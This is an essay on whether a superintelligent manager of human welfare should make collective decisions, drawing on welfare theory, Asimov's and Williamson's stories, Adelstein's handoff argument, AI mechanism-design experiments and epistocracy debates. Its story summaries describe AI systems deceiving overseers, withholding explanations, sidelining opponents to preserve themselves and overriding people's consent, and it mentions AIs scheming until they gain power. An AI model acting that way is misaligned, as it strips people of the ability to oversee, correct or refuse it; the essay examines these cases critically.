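# Should a Superintelligence That Manages Human Welfare Make Collective Decisions? Delegation and the Limits of Paternalism

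## What a superintelligent manager of human welfare would be, and what it would decide

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human judgement in nearly every field, including planning and politics. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether people could control such a system. If they could, and they put it in charge of human wellbeing, they would still have to decide whether it should also make the decisions that bind everybody, and how far it may overrule a person for that person's own good. In this report, a welfare manager is a superintelligence given the job of promoting the wellbeing of the people it serves.

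Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use a similar definition, "general artificial intelligence greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans". They think it could bring gains such as longer lives, better health and greater subjective wellbeing, so managing human welfare is a natural job to imagine for it. They assume it will arrive this century and invite doubters to read the analysis as an intellectual exercise. What follows can sensibly be read the same way. No system in use in October 2026 fits the definition. The strongest outdo most specialists at some tasks in mathematics and programming, but people still choose their aims and check much of their work.

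Assume also that the manager is competent and means well. This is generous, since Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that the risk of destruction by AI, including human extinction, would not be very small. But the assumption makes the remaining problems easier to see. Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, divide these into a "getting started" problem and a "destination" problem. The first is telling the machines precisely enough what to look for when people are themselves confused and divided about their ideals. The second is that people who put themselves in the hands of moral guides may give up their autonomy, even if the machine is well made.

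Being right about people's welfare doesn't obviously entitle a superintelligence to decide for them, even if it is also better at ethics and knows how much autonomy matters. A surgeon can be right about an operation and still need the patient's permission. There is also a practical problem. Readers of a thought experiment can stipulate that the manager is good, but the people living under it would have to find out, with much weaker judgement than its own.

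### What the manager would be trying to produce

Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well when it contains a lot of pleasure and little suffering. Preference theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want, whether or not getting it feels good. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, make a life better even for somebody who neither enjoys nor wants them. All three agree in ordinary cases, for example that a broken leg is bad for you.

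They differ in a case like that of a 74-year-old widower with a weak heart who farms sheep alone in the hills. The winters make him miserable, but he wants to stay on the farm until he dies. He hasn't spoken to his brother in twenty years and doesn't want to.

A hedonist manager would try to get him into a warm flat in town with company downstairs. If it predicted, correctly, that he would stop missing the farm by spring, it would count his wish to stay only as a few months of distress. A preference-satisfying manager would mend his roof, arrange for someone to deliver his pills, and leave both him and his brother alone, even though he would have more miserable winters. A manager working from an objective list might keep him on the farm, since running it is an achievement, while quietly trying to reconcile the brothers, though neither had asked for that. How hard it pushed would depend on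 whether the list included running one's own life, which many philosophers would include.

A superintelligence could presumably change the farmer as well as his circumstances, so the choice of an account of welfare matters far more for it than for a social worker. If a safe drug made him content anywhere, a hedonist would struggle to say what was wrong with giving it to him. Preference theorists have to decide whether to count wants that the manager itself created. If they do, the easiest way to satisfy people is to make them want what they already have. Most preference theorists would look for a way to exclude such wants, but then the manager needs a theory of which wants are really the farmer's own, and it is no longer simply giving him what he asks for.

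### Whose decision it is, and how much of it people hand over

Some of the farmer's private decisions mainly affect him, such as continuing to lift hay bales against his doctor's advice. Others also affect other people, such as driving to market when his heart might stop at the wheel. A collective decision binds every member of a group, including those who disagree, as when the county council closes the clinic in his valley.

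If the manager stops a man lifting hay bales, without his consent and for his own good, that is paternalism. Taking away his driving licence needn't be, because it protects other people on the road. The manager can always leave the decision about the bales to him, but a council can't leave the decision about a clinic to each resident, because the clinic will be open or closed for all of them. So someone could consistently want the manager to control the health budget but not their personal choices, or the reverse.

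There is no sharp boundary between private acts and acts that affect others, because nearly everything a person does has some effect on someone. If the farmer collapses in the barn, he will tie up an ambulance. People mostly ignore effects this small because they can't trace them. A superintelligent manager that could trace them would find fewer and fewer decisions that were purely the farmer's business, even if its principles stayed the same. Anyone who wants a protected private sphere would probably have to define it by rule instead of by calculating effects.

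Delegation, giving another agent the power to decide, comes in degrees. Using the clinic again:

- With advice, the manager reports that the money would save more lives if the council spent it on a second ambulance. Nothing happens until the council votes.
- With a default that people can reject, the clinic closes in ninety days unless the council votes to keep it.
- With a limited mandate, the council gives the manager the county's health budget and a set of rules. The manager closes the clinic, and the council can't reverse that one decision, though it can rewrite the rules or end the mandate.
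- With final authority, the manager closes the clinic and no human body has the power to overturn the decision or narrow the manager's remit while the grant lasts.

Whether people can take power back depends on more than how much of it they delegate. A council could grant final authority for ten years and get it back when the term ran out. It could also merely take advice, but for so long that nobody on the staff remembered how to plan a health service. To revoke a grant of power, people need the legal right to do so, but they also have to be able to notice that something has gone wrong and to run things afterwards. Without those abilities, a power that is legally revocable can become permanent even though nobody decided that it should.

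### Two stories about machines that mean well

Science fiction writers worked through much of this shortly after the Second World War. Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) is set in 2052, when four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the world economy. They follow Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Famine, unemployment and war have ended. Formally the Machines only advise, since they can't enforce their answers. The regional officials disagree about how much control the Machines have in practice. The one in Shanghai admits that his job is largely a sinecure. His colleague in the Tropics says of the Machine, "We do what it says," but then calls it a labour-saving device that people could do without.

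Small errors have begun to appear. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, discovers that executives connected with the errors belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He concludes that they have been ignoring instructions and wants to outlaw the society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that disobedience can't account for the errors. Whenever an executive departs from a Machine's directions, the Machine uses the departure as data for the next problem. It can then estimate how far and in which direction he will stray, and bias its next answer just enough that his disobedience leads to the best result.

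Calvin thinks the Machines are making the errors on purpose. In her account, they have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole and concluded that nothing would harm the economy more than their own destruction, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence. The owner of an iodine plant loses it and takes a lesser job with a competitor, and the canal engineer resigns, but nobody goes hungry. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine to explain the steel figures, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks it answered this way out of kindness, because the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy.

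Calvin concedes that she is guessing. If she is right, the Machines' advice has become a final authority that no one granted, and it is permanent because the Machines have removed the people who might have withdrawn it. No human can audit the Machines either, because each is the product of ten rounds of design in which one artificial brain did the calculations for the next. Humans also don't know what the Machines are aiming at. Calvin supposes that the best life for humanity might be pastoral, urban, or ruled by caste, and that only the Machines know which. She defends their silence on hedonist grounds, which offer no justification to people who would prefer to know even if it made them less content.

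Byerley finds all this horrible. Calvin answers that humanity never had a say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it didn't understand. This seems to me the weakest step in her case, or at least the one that most needs an argument. Unlike a drought, the Machines have reasons that they could disclose and choose to withhold, and political philosophers use the word "domination" for being subject to a power that can interfere at its own discretion.

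Three years earlier, Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947) had presented the opposite picture. Sleek black robots called humanoids open a shop in a small town under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". Underhill, who sells an older, clumsier kind of robot, finds a humanoid in his office asking him to sign over his property in exchange for lifelong service. He says he would rather run his own business and support his own family. "You have no choice, really," it tells him. His bank stops lending to him. One of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work any more. When Underhill, distracted, drives into cross traffic, the humanoid that pulls him over doesn't want to punish him. It explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that complete supervision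 will make the police unnecessary.

*Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006) describes humanoids that won't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces, or read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in danger. They operate on the brains of people who find the protection frustrating, to remove the impulse to rebel and the memory of it. A strict hedonist would have to count the operation as a success if it worked.

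The humanoids ignored every distinction between kinds of decision. They took over Underhill's driving, which did endanger other people, and his wife's cooking, which was her own affair. The end of all human enterprise was clearly a collective outcome, yet nobody voted on it. It came about one household at a time, through free trials that most people gladly accepted, and Underhill's refusal had no effect once his customers, staff and bank had switched to the humanoids.

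Stoddard points out that both sets of machines follow nearly the same rules, and he reads the stories as two views of the planned economy, one from a writer who welcomed it and one from a writer who cared more about individual liberty. The texts support this reading, since both deal openly with who owns and runs industry. The stories also differ in what the machines count as harm. Asimov's Machines are concerned mainly with economic dislocation and injure individuals as little as they can, while Williamson's humanoids count every possible cut, crash and sad ending. In both stories, protection outranks obedience. Asimov wrote this priority into his Second Law, under which a robot must obey people except where obeying would conflict with the First Law. People therefore get the final say only when the machine sees no harm in it. Asimov and Williamson chose their endings, so neither story is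 evidence of what a real system would do, but the stories do show that good intentions and great competence are compatible with either ending.

### The moral zoo and the hospital budget

Price and Vold suggest that machines that held to high moral standards would discourage lapses people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group over strangers. This would be a subtler loss than a ban on kitchen knives. The machines might do this so well "that we don't notice the fences", and Price and Vold ask whether anyone wants "a life in a well-curated moral zoo".

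They concede that losing the freedom to behave badly is often progress, and give as examples the freedom to keep slaves, to put children to work in factories and to smoke in restaurants. They don't distinguish these limits, which people imposed on one another through laws that others could contest and repeal, from the limits on zoo animals, which have no say in their confinement. If that lack of say is what's wrong with a zoo, then a manager that banned child labour on its own authority would be running one, but a manager that persuaded a legislature to pass the same ban would not. A fair amount of the disagreement about welfare managers is over whether this difference matters. Some people will find it hard to accept that it does, because the child in the factory has little reason to care who wrote the rule. Others will think that a society that can't make or unmake its own rules has lost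 something even when all the rules are good.

Price and Vold's practical example is an AI that allocates resources in a health system. They think it might do this much more fairly and efficiently than people do, which would benefit patients and taxpayers. Its designers would have to specify the goals correctly, for instance to avoid discrimination, and senior doctors would lose some of their discretion. That loss would matter less to most patients than it might seem, because they don't have this discretion today. They would be exchanging one decision-maker for another, and would want to know whether they could still question the result.

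Which decisions the system makes also matters. Refusing an operation is the patient's own business, but refusing to isolate with an infectious disease puts others at risk, and dividing a fixed budget between dialysis and hip replacements is a collective decision that somebody has to make. A hospital could take the system's ranking of treatments as advice, let it stand unless a doctor objects, hand over the budget for a year, or allow no appeal at all. The ranking would depend on the system's account of welfare. A hedonist allocator would put pain relief near the top. One that served preferences would fund what patients most wanted, including treatments that did little for them. One with an objective list might spend heavily on restoring mobility to people who had adapted to life without it and said they were content.

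## The case for letting it make collective decisions

The case for giving a superintelligence the hospital's budget carries over to much larger decisions, such as how to respond to a pandemic or whether to go to war. It runs in four steps:

1. Some collective decisions matter enormously.
2. People often make them badly.
3. A superintelligence with good aims would make them better.
4. Whoever would make a decision better should make it.

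If all four premises are true, the superintelligence should make these decisions. The last premise is the most controversial because it goes from a fact about ability to a claim about authority, and knowing best may not give anyone a right to rule. The third also needs support, because people disagree about the standard for calling one decision better than another.

### Adelstein's version

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the blogger Matthew Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), is the fullest recent statement of the argument. He wants people to hand over most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason about ethics and revise their values when they meet a good argument. These AIs differ somewhat from a manager of human welfare because they would pursue whatever is objectively best or, if nothing is, a compromise among the moral views that people would reach on reflection.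 They would also count the interests of animals and of digital minds (conscious computer programs), if these are possible.

Adelstein thinks the stakes are enormous, because nearly all usable resources lie outside the solar system and nearly all future minds may be digital. He guesses that a world run on a reasonable moral compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that an unguided, human-run world like the present one would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of what is possible. These figures depend heavily on value adding up across very large numbers of minds. Someone who mainly wants existing people to have decent lives will find the unguided world much less disastrous.

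He gives three reasons to expect AIs to make better decisions than people: virtue, intellect and speed. Evolution didn't select people for goodness, whereas developers can train an AI with moral aims, so he sees little limit to how compassionate or scrupulous it could become. He thinks current models are already friendlier and more reflective than people, but the way they answer questions is much weaker evidence of how they would act if they controlled a treasury or an army.

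Intellect matters because many of the hard decisions ahead depend on facts as well as values. His examples include dividing up resources in space so that rivals don't waste them in competition, and stopping small groups from using future weapons against whole civilisations. A superintelligence would be better at such questions more or less by definition. Speed matters because rapid technological change may force decisions faster than people can think them through. However, *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that events might slow down once AIs were in charge. If the AIs could settle whatever rivalry had made everyone hurry, speed would be a reason to let them negotiate a truce, but not a reason to keep delegating once they had done so.

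The strongest argument in Adelstein's essay for letting AIs decide instead of only advising seems to be that advice may not correct our moral errors. He points out that every past society made grave ones, and that it would be suspicious if ours were the exception. He thinks we wrongly neglect suffering among wild animals, and he doubts that advice would change this, since most people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. People also accept most readily the corrections they were least opposed to, so the errors that survive good advice will be the ones they most want to keep. One difficulty is that the argument supports delegation exactly where people disagree with the system most, and where they would find it hardest to tell a moral correction from a malfunction.

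Adelstein compares human vetoes over a superintelligence to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning in chess, whereas much of a legislature's work is to settle, for the time being, what counts as a good outcome.

### His conditions, and what humans would keep

Adelstein wouldn't hand over anything yet. He wants strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming by behaving well only until they have power. He also wants them to be good at philosophy, willing to keep revising their values, consistent in what they want, and intelligent enough for the decisions they take on. They should have a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as in running a company, and people should make the big decisions in consultation with them for a while. He says current AIs aren't consistent enough in what they want.

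The philosophy condition is the hardest to check. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. But philosophers disagree about the questions that matter most to his argument, so there are no agreed answers to test the AIs against. The same objection appears in an AI-generated critique that a reader posted on the newsletter of Forethought, the research group where Adelstein wrote the essay. Adelstein has also discussed letting AIs help design the tests, but Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that having AIs evaluate themselves in this way would work well enough.

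People could also apply the conditions too late. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. An army could come to depend on AIs whose loyalty nobody had established, even though human officers still signed every order. Examining the AIs carefully before giving them formal authority would then protect people less than it seemed to, because the AIs could already do great harm.

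Adelstein responds to the obvious objection, that handing over power disenfranchises humans, by noting that people already delegate to elected representatives and deny children the vote, and that nobody thinks the public must be consulted about which cancer treatments to develop. He finds it plausible that voting is valuable only because of the decisions it leads to. Even if it has value of its own, he thinks billions of beings might benefit for each human who lost a say. However, voters can dismiss their representatives, which the comparison leaves out. Adelstein would like an early handover to be reversible too, through something like a constitutional convention. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that people would then have to keep up their skill at governing when it looked least necessary.

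His more unusual reply is that digital minds may come to outnumber humans so heavily that keeping power in human hands would itself disenfranchise almost everybody. One remedy would be to give digital minds political rights, and their votes would then settle most questions. This is a serious argument, but it does not support the claim that the better decider should decide. If digital minds deserve votes because they have interests, they deserve them whether or not they are wise, as people do. The argument also has no force if the superintelligence is a tool without interests of its own.

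Adelstein also proposes a deal in which humans would get "unfettered control over the solar system" and a large share of resources, while the AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He thinks both sides could have most of what they want, because most people care little about distant galaxies. He accepts that humans might go on making serious moral mistakes nearby, but thinks the deal would still be worthwhile. Humans might not be able to enforce it, though, since AIs that controlled the rest of the universe would presumably be much stronger.

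Still, the deal leaves a lot to humans, because schools, hospitals, taxes, prisons and nearly everything else that legislatures argue about are in the solar system. So on Adelstein's own terms, people could refuse to let a superintelligence make collective decisions on Earth without losing most of the value he is worried about. A case for letting it decide about the clinic has to rest on considerations about life on Earth.

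### A coordination failure in numbers

One argument for letting a superintelligence make collective decisions starts from situations where people all act sensibly but end up worse off. Economists study these with the public goods game. Suppose four people each have 20 units of money and decide privately how much to put into a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, regardless of who contributed.

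A contributed unit becomes 1.6 units, and its giver gets back a quarter of that, or 0.4. The other 1.2 goes to the other three. Giving a unit therefore costs the giver 0.6, whatever anyone else does. Here is what one player ends up with:

| | Gives all 20 | Keeps all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The other three give everything | 32 | 44 |
| The other three keep everything | 8 | 20 |

If all four give their 20, the fund of 80 grows to 128 and each gets 32. If one holds back, the fund of 60 grows to 96, so the holdout gets 24 from it on top of the 20 they kept. Keeping the money leaves a player with 12 more whatever the others do. Self-interested players will therefore all keep it and finish with 20, although they could all have had 32. Better advice wouldn't help them, because they have made no arithmetic mistake. In this sense a group can decide badly even though none of its members does. Overfishing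 and arms races have a similar structure.

Now suppose the four agree to a fine of 0.7 for each unit held back. Someone who keeps all 20 while the others give pays 14 in fines and ends with 30, less than the 32 from giving. If the others keep their money, a player ends with 8 by giving and 6 by keeping. Giving is now better in both cases, and once everyone gives, nobody pays a fine. All four have reason to vote for the rule, since each gains 12 by it.

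To run this scheme, the enforcer has to see what people contribute and be able to collect fines. It doesn't have to know what makes anyone's life go well, except that each person would rather have more money than less, so a clerk with a ledger could do the job. Sometimes even the fine is unnecessary. *Deep mechanism design*, a paper on using AI to write such rules, points out that if everyone starts with the same amount, paying people back in proportion to what they gave removes the dilemma, since each contributed unit then returns 1.6 to its giver. That won't work for a flood barrier, which also protects neighbours who don't contribute, so someone has to make them pay.

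The example therefore supports a narrow mandate to enforce a particular rule. A supporter of a general manager could reply that real problems are more complicated. People start with different amounts, dispute what each person owes, and need fishing rules that don't undermine energy rules. That is a good reason to want a superintelligence to design the rules, but people could still decide whether to adopt them.

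Conflicts between states are harder because there is no official to enforce agreements between them. An enforcer able to fine a nuclear power for breaking an arms treaty would be very powerful even if its remit were narrow, and people would have to worry about what else it could do with that power. Even so, their reason for choosing it to enforce a treaty would not be a reason to let it run their schools.

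### When an AI writes the rules

Researchers have tested AI as a designer of rules. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a game in which four players contributed coins to a shared fund, which was then multiplied by 1.6. In most groups one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received fewer, sometimes only 2. When the players shared the fund equally, contributions fell over ten rounds.

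The team, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate them. Another AI then searched for a way to divide the fund that would win the imitation players' votes. The resulting rule rewarded people for the share of their own coins they gave, which helped those who started with little. It returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. New players tried this rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play again for money.

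The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal division and 60.8% against a rule that paid each player strictly by contribution. It won 54.5% against a rule that paid players by the share of their own coins they gave, without the penalty for giving too little, but there was no reliable difference in the most unequal groups. Koster and colleagues trained 61 people for about an hour to divide the fund themselves, paying them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the AI.

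Participants voted with real money at stake, but they earned at most £8, and the vote governed only four more rounds. They also didn't know which referee was an AI, and Koster and colleagues concede that some, had they known, might have preferred a human for that reason alone. The researchers chose the AI's objective, and the players made the final decision. Koster and colleagues explicitly deny that the results support government by AI, and say that elected people should remain responsible for carrying out policy.

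In a later experiment, reported in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained an AI planner to maximise players' total earnings instead of votes. Each of 160 groups of four drew on a shared pool that grew when players paid money back and could run dry. Equal allocation kept only 5% of groups going for all 40 rounds. Allocation in proportion to past repayments kept 60% going, but never with all four players still taking part, because people who received little had little to repay and so received even less. Under the AI planner, 65% of groups lasted, and in 55% of those all four players were still taking part. The planner's groups also earned about 150% more than groups under the best of the simpler rules.

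The planner gave generously when the pool was full and cut off people who failed to repay, usually for a short time. Missing a few rounds costs a player pennies, but no result from this game could justify a manager cutting people off from food or medicine in the same way. Koster and colleagues then studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a simple rule that imitated it, which may be their most useful finding. The rule performed about as well and was more popular with players, and people could apply it without the planner.

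*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), the newest work in this line, extends it to networks where every participant is also a local pool that others draw on. The AI planner only redistributes what each pool produces and doesn't control anyone's strategy. Because the players are simulated, with strategies that evolve according to their payoffs, the results are evidence about whether such rules could function in a more complicated economy, but not about whether people would tolerate them.

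### When an AI drafts what the group thinks

Everyone in Koster's games wanted money, but political groups often have to work out what they want. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this called the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist of democratic discussion. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people, privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes. Members then ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner and ranked a set of revised versions.

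The experiments involved 5,734 people. In 75 groups, one member acted as a human mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In the main experiments, members agreed more after deliberation, and the majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points. That lead didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. People with the minority view made up 29% of groups on average, and the revised statements gave their views a weight of about 36%.

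Tessler and colleagues then ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, and found a similar rise in agreement. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The rise in agreement doesn't show that the groups moved towards better answers. The machine can't check facts, and its developers say that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that such bodies normally hear. The team looked for signs that slanted statements had caused the shifts in opinion and found none. That is reassuring about a system with no plans of its own, but a superintelligence that wanted to steer people could presumably do so in ways this kind of test would miss.

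*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, if the point of deliberating is for people to reason with one another as autonomous speakers. In a follow-up discussion, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well such tools perform. They also explain that designers can adjust how the system combines people's rankings, for instance to strengthen minority voices. An earlier version of the system explored several options, from counting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied person. Somebody has to choose among these options, and the machine can't make that collective decision by applying its own formula. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further by having AI representatives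 deliberate on people's behalf, since reading and replying takes more attention than most people can spare.

The experiments are decent evidence that AI can find rules and wording that people prefer to what briefly trained amateurs produce. In all of them, people chose the objective, compared the results with an alternative and could leave. They provide little evidence about life under an AI with final authority, where no one could leave and losing might mean losing a home. Larger trials would help with some of this. For example, a town could let an AI allocate its water for a year, with serious consequences for farmers. But the town would have to be able to end the trial, so the trial wouldn't test permanent power.

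### Knowledge that no one has in one place

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known objection to central planning in the 1940s, arguing that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns temporary local circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less without needing to know why. Hayek later added that competition leads people to discover facts that nobody would otherwise have known. On this view, some of the knowledge a planner lacks doesn't exist until people have tried things and chosen.

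Defenders of a superintelligence can reply that it could gather far more information than any planning ministry. It could talk to every farmer each morning and notice a half-empty ship before the captain did. The Koster experiments give this reply some support. In the 2024 study, neural networks trained on human play predicted very closely how new groups would behave, even under a planner that no human had encountered before.

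Koster and colleagues' 2022 experiments also show how much depends on observing real people. They trained a second version of their system without human data, using simulated players who learned to maximise their own returns. In unequal groups, this version paid mostly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. Of 736 people, 57.2% preferred the version that had learned from human behaviour. A superintelligence would surely start with a better model of people than those simulated players, but it would still have to keep the model up to date. That would involve either a great deal of surveillance or asking people what they want, and people who know that their answers determine what they receive have a reason to exaggerate. Tessler and colleagues raise this problem for systems that weigh how strongly people say they feel, and it is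 one reason to use rankings instead.

Readers of Adelstein's essay argued about the same point on Forethought's newsletter. One said that a superintelligence should easily be able to assess everybody's values, since AI models already aggregate huge amounts of data. Another replied that the data about people's values mostly doesn't exist. People keep telling this second reader, always wrongly, why he or she voted for Brexit, and the reader doubted that even a superintelligence could work out anyone's true values from a vote. The first reader is probably right about knowledge that exists but is scattered, since a superintelligence could ask people about their values instead of relying on one vote. Its advantage is smaller where people haven't yet made up their minds. In two-thirds of the rounds with the Habermas Machine, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current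 view better than what they had written at the start.

Tessler and colleagues describe a larger example. In the early 2000s the United States allocated kidneys for transplant by time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and whether it ignored medical urgency. Over twenty years, many rounds of public consultation led to a new formula that weighed ten factors, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. A superintelligence could have run the consultation in weeks and predicted most of the objections, which would have mattered a great deal to people who died waiting. But some participants probably discovered what they thought was fair only when they had to weigh their own place in the queue against a stranger's. To save the time they needed for that as well, the superintelligence would have to act on its prediction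 of what they would conclude.

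## Whether knowing best gives a right to rule

Even if the superintelligence had predicted the kidney formula correctly, someone would still have needed the authority to impose it on surgeons who disagreed and on patients it moved down the list. The last premise of the case for delegation is that whoever decides best should have that authority. Philosophers have argued about this premise since Plato proposed rule by philosopher kings, and they now call the general idea epistocracy, or rule by those who know more.

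### The expert and the boss

The argument for epistocracy makes three claims:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. Some people know the better answers, or find them more reliably than the rest.
3. Those who know better should have authority over those who know less.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) notes that many democrats reject one of the first two claims, holding either that politics is a matter of taste or that political knowledge is spread evenly. The philosopher David Estlund finds neither reply convincing. Anyone who believes that sex discrimination is unjust already accepts that political questions can have true answers, and nearly everybody thinks that some people's political judgement is terrible. A superintelligence would make the second claim even harder to deny, at least about matters of fact.

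Estlund rejects the third claim. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), compares politics with medicine. A doctor may know that you need an operation, but the right to perform it comes mainly from your consent. Hardly anyone has consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis. Estlund argues that expertise is not enough, because if being right gave people the right to rule, the followers of whichever religion is true would be entitled to rule everyone else. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a reply to the economist Bryan Caplan, he adds that the argument is no better when made for economists than for Catholics.

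Estlund thinks a claim to expertise can support authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept it, including many who are mistaken about other things. Objections from the crazy or the vicious don't count, so a racist can't block a law on equal treatment. Estlund admits that the line between reasonable and unreasonable people needs more work. He conjectures that no ranking of citizens into knowers and non-knowers would meet this standard. Even if researchers correct for race, class and sex, educated people may share some other bias that nobody has thought to look for, and a reasonable person could worry about that.

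Only part of this objection applies to a superintelligence. Its rule wouldn't place one class of citizens above another, but it might have picked up a bias in training that its developers missed. A Catholic and an atheist could both accept its estimate of how many lives a second ambulance would save, yet neither would have to accept its view on embryo research. If reasonable people stopped doubting its moral judgement too, it would pass Estlund's test. The objection therefore rules out government by a superintelligence only while reasonable people doubt it, and leaves open whether they could reasonably keep doubting a system that had been right for fifty years about everything they could check.

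Estlund's positive account of democracy gives supporters of the welfare manager another argument. He compares an election to a jury trial. A jailer must not free a convicted prisoner merely because he privately thinks the jury got it wrong, and the verdict has this force partly because trials tend to reach the right answer, in a way that all reasonable views can recognise. Estlund thinks that people with no criminal justice system would be wrong to refuse one like this if it were offered, and that their wrongful refusal would bind them as consent would have. A supporter of the welfare manager can say the same about a system that visibly prevents famines. Estlund would reply that the claim that the system is reliable must first be generally acceptable, but the two sides would then agree that reliability matters and disagree about what reasonable people could come to accept.

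In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) asks his fellow democrats the harder question of how much weight democracy should have against an alternative that would do profoundly better. He says democracy doesn't free anyone from the will of others but offers symmetry, since nobody has a legal power over another person that the other lacks in return. Children's right against interference gives way when an adult could prevent them from making a serious mistake. Estlund asks why the right against unequal rule shouldn't also give way if voters are bad enough at deciding, and he thinks democrats need an answer.

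Two details of his discussion matter for a superintelligence. First, nobody may take over a competent adult's choices just because they are more competent, however large the gap in ability, so the manager would have to show that human voters fall below some minimum standard. Second, and in the manager's favor, political decisions mostly affect other people, so voters can't claim, as the farmer can with his hay bales, that the risk is their own.

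### A right not to be ruled badly

Jason Brennan, a leading defender of epistocracy, agrees that knowing better doesn't entitle anyone to rule. His argument starts from the people subject to a decision. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) describes three juries that convict a defendant. One ignored the evidence, one relied on bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicted because it disliked the defendant's religion. Brennan thinks it would be unjust to enforce any of these verdicts, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. On his view, enforcing them would still be unjust if most juries were conscientious, or if these three had handled their other cases well.

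From this Brennan draws a competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. He applies it to electorates, whose choices can start wars and deepen recessions. Voters who decide at random are then like the inattentive jury, and he would exclude people from voting if they can't show basic competence. He concedes that restricted voting may fail Estlund's test of general acceptability. If it does, he thinks both restricted voting and universal suffrage are unjust, but universal suffrage is more so.

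In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post that previews his book *Against Democracy*, Brennan restates this as an "anti-authority tenet". Under this tenet, incompetence justifies keeping people out of power but leaves open what, if anything, justifies putting someone else in. He also agrees with Aristotle that no philosopher kings are available, because real people aren't wise enough, governing is too much work for one person, and the office would attract people who wanted to abuse it. A superintelligence might be wise enough and could do the work, but the office would still attract abusers, who would try to control the machine.

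Brennan's principle supports the welfare manager less than the manager's supporters might hope, because it sets only a minimum standard of competence, as the rule about juries does. Courts don't overturn a verdict because a more capable jury was available, and careful voters don't become incompetent when a superintelligence is switched on. However, the minimum can rise. A surgeon who operates today without looking at an available scan is negligent, although surgeons a century ago had to work without one. Voters who ignored a highly reliable adviser that was easy to consult might be negligent in the same way. On this reading, the principle would oblige them to consult the superintelligence and take its answer seriously, but not to obey it.

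Brennan's principle could also count against the manager. Brennan judges a decision by how someone reached it, and allows that a bad process can produce a correct result. People who couldn't follow the manager's reasoning would have trouble telling a competent decision from a lucky one. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that epistocrats have no way to identify politically competent voters. Tests could easily show that a superintelligence knew more economics than any voter, but it's much less clear what test would show that it was morally reasonable, which Brennan's principle also requires.

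### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, offers a more promising account. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, better than they would by following their own judgement. The sheep farmer has good reason not to poison the stream but doesn't know how much fertiliser it can take. If an environment agency does know, he does better by obeying its limit, even if he doesn't understand the chemistry. The clerk who collects fines in the public goods game gets authority in much the same way, by helping the players do what they all have reason to do.

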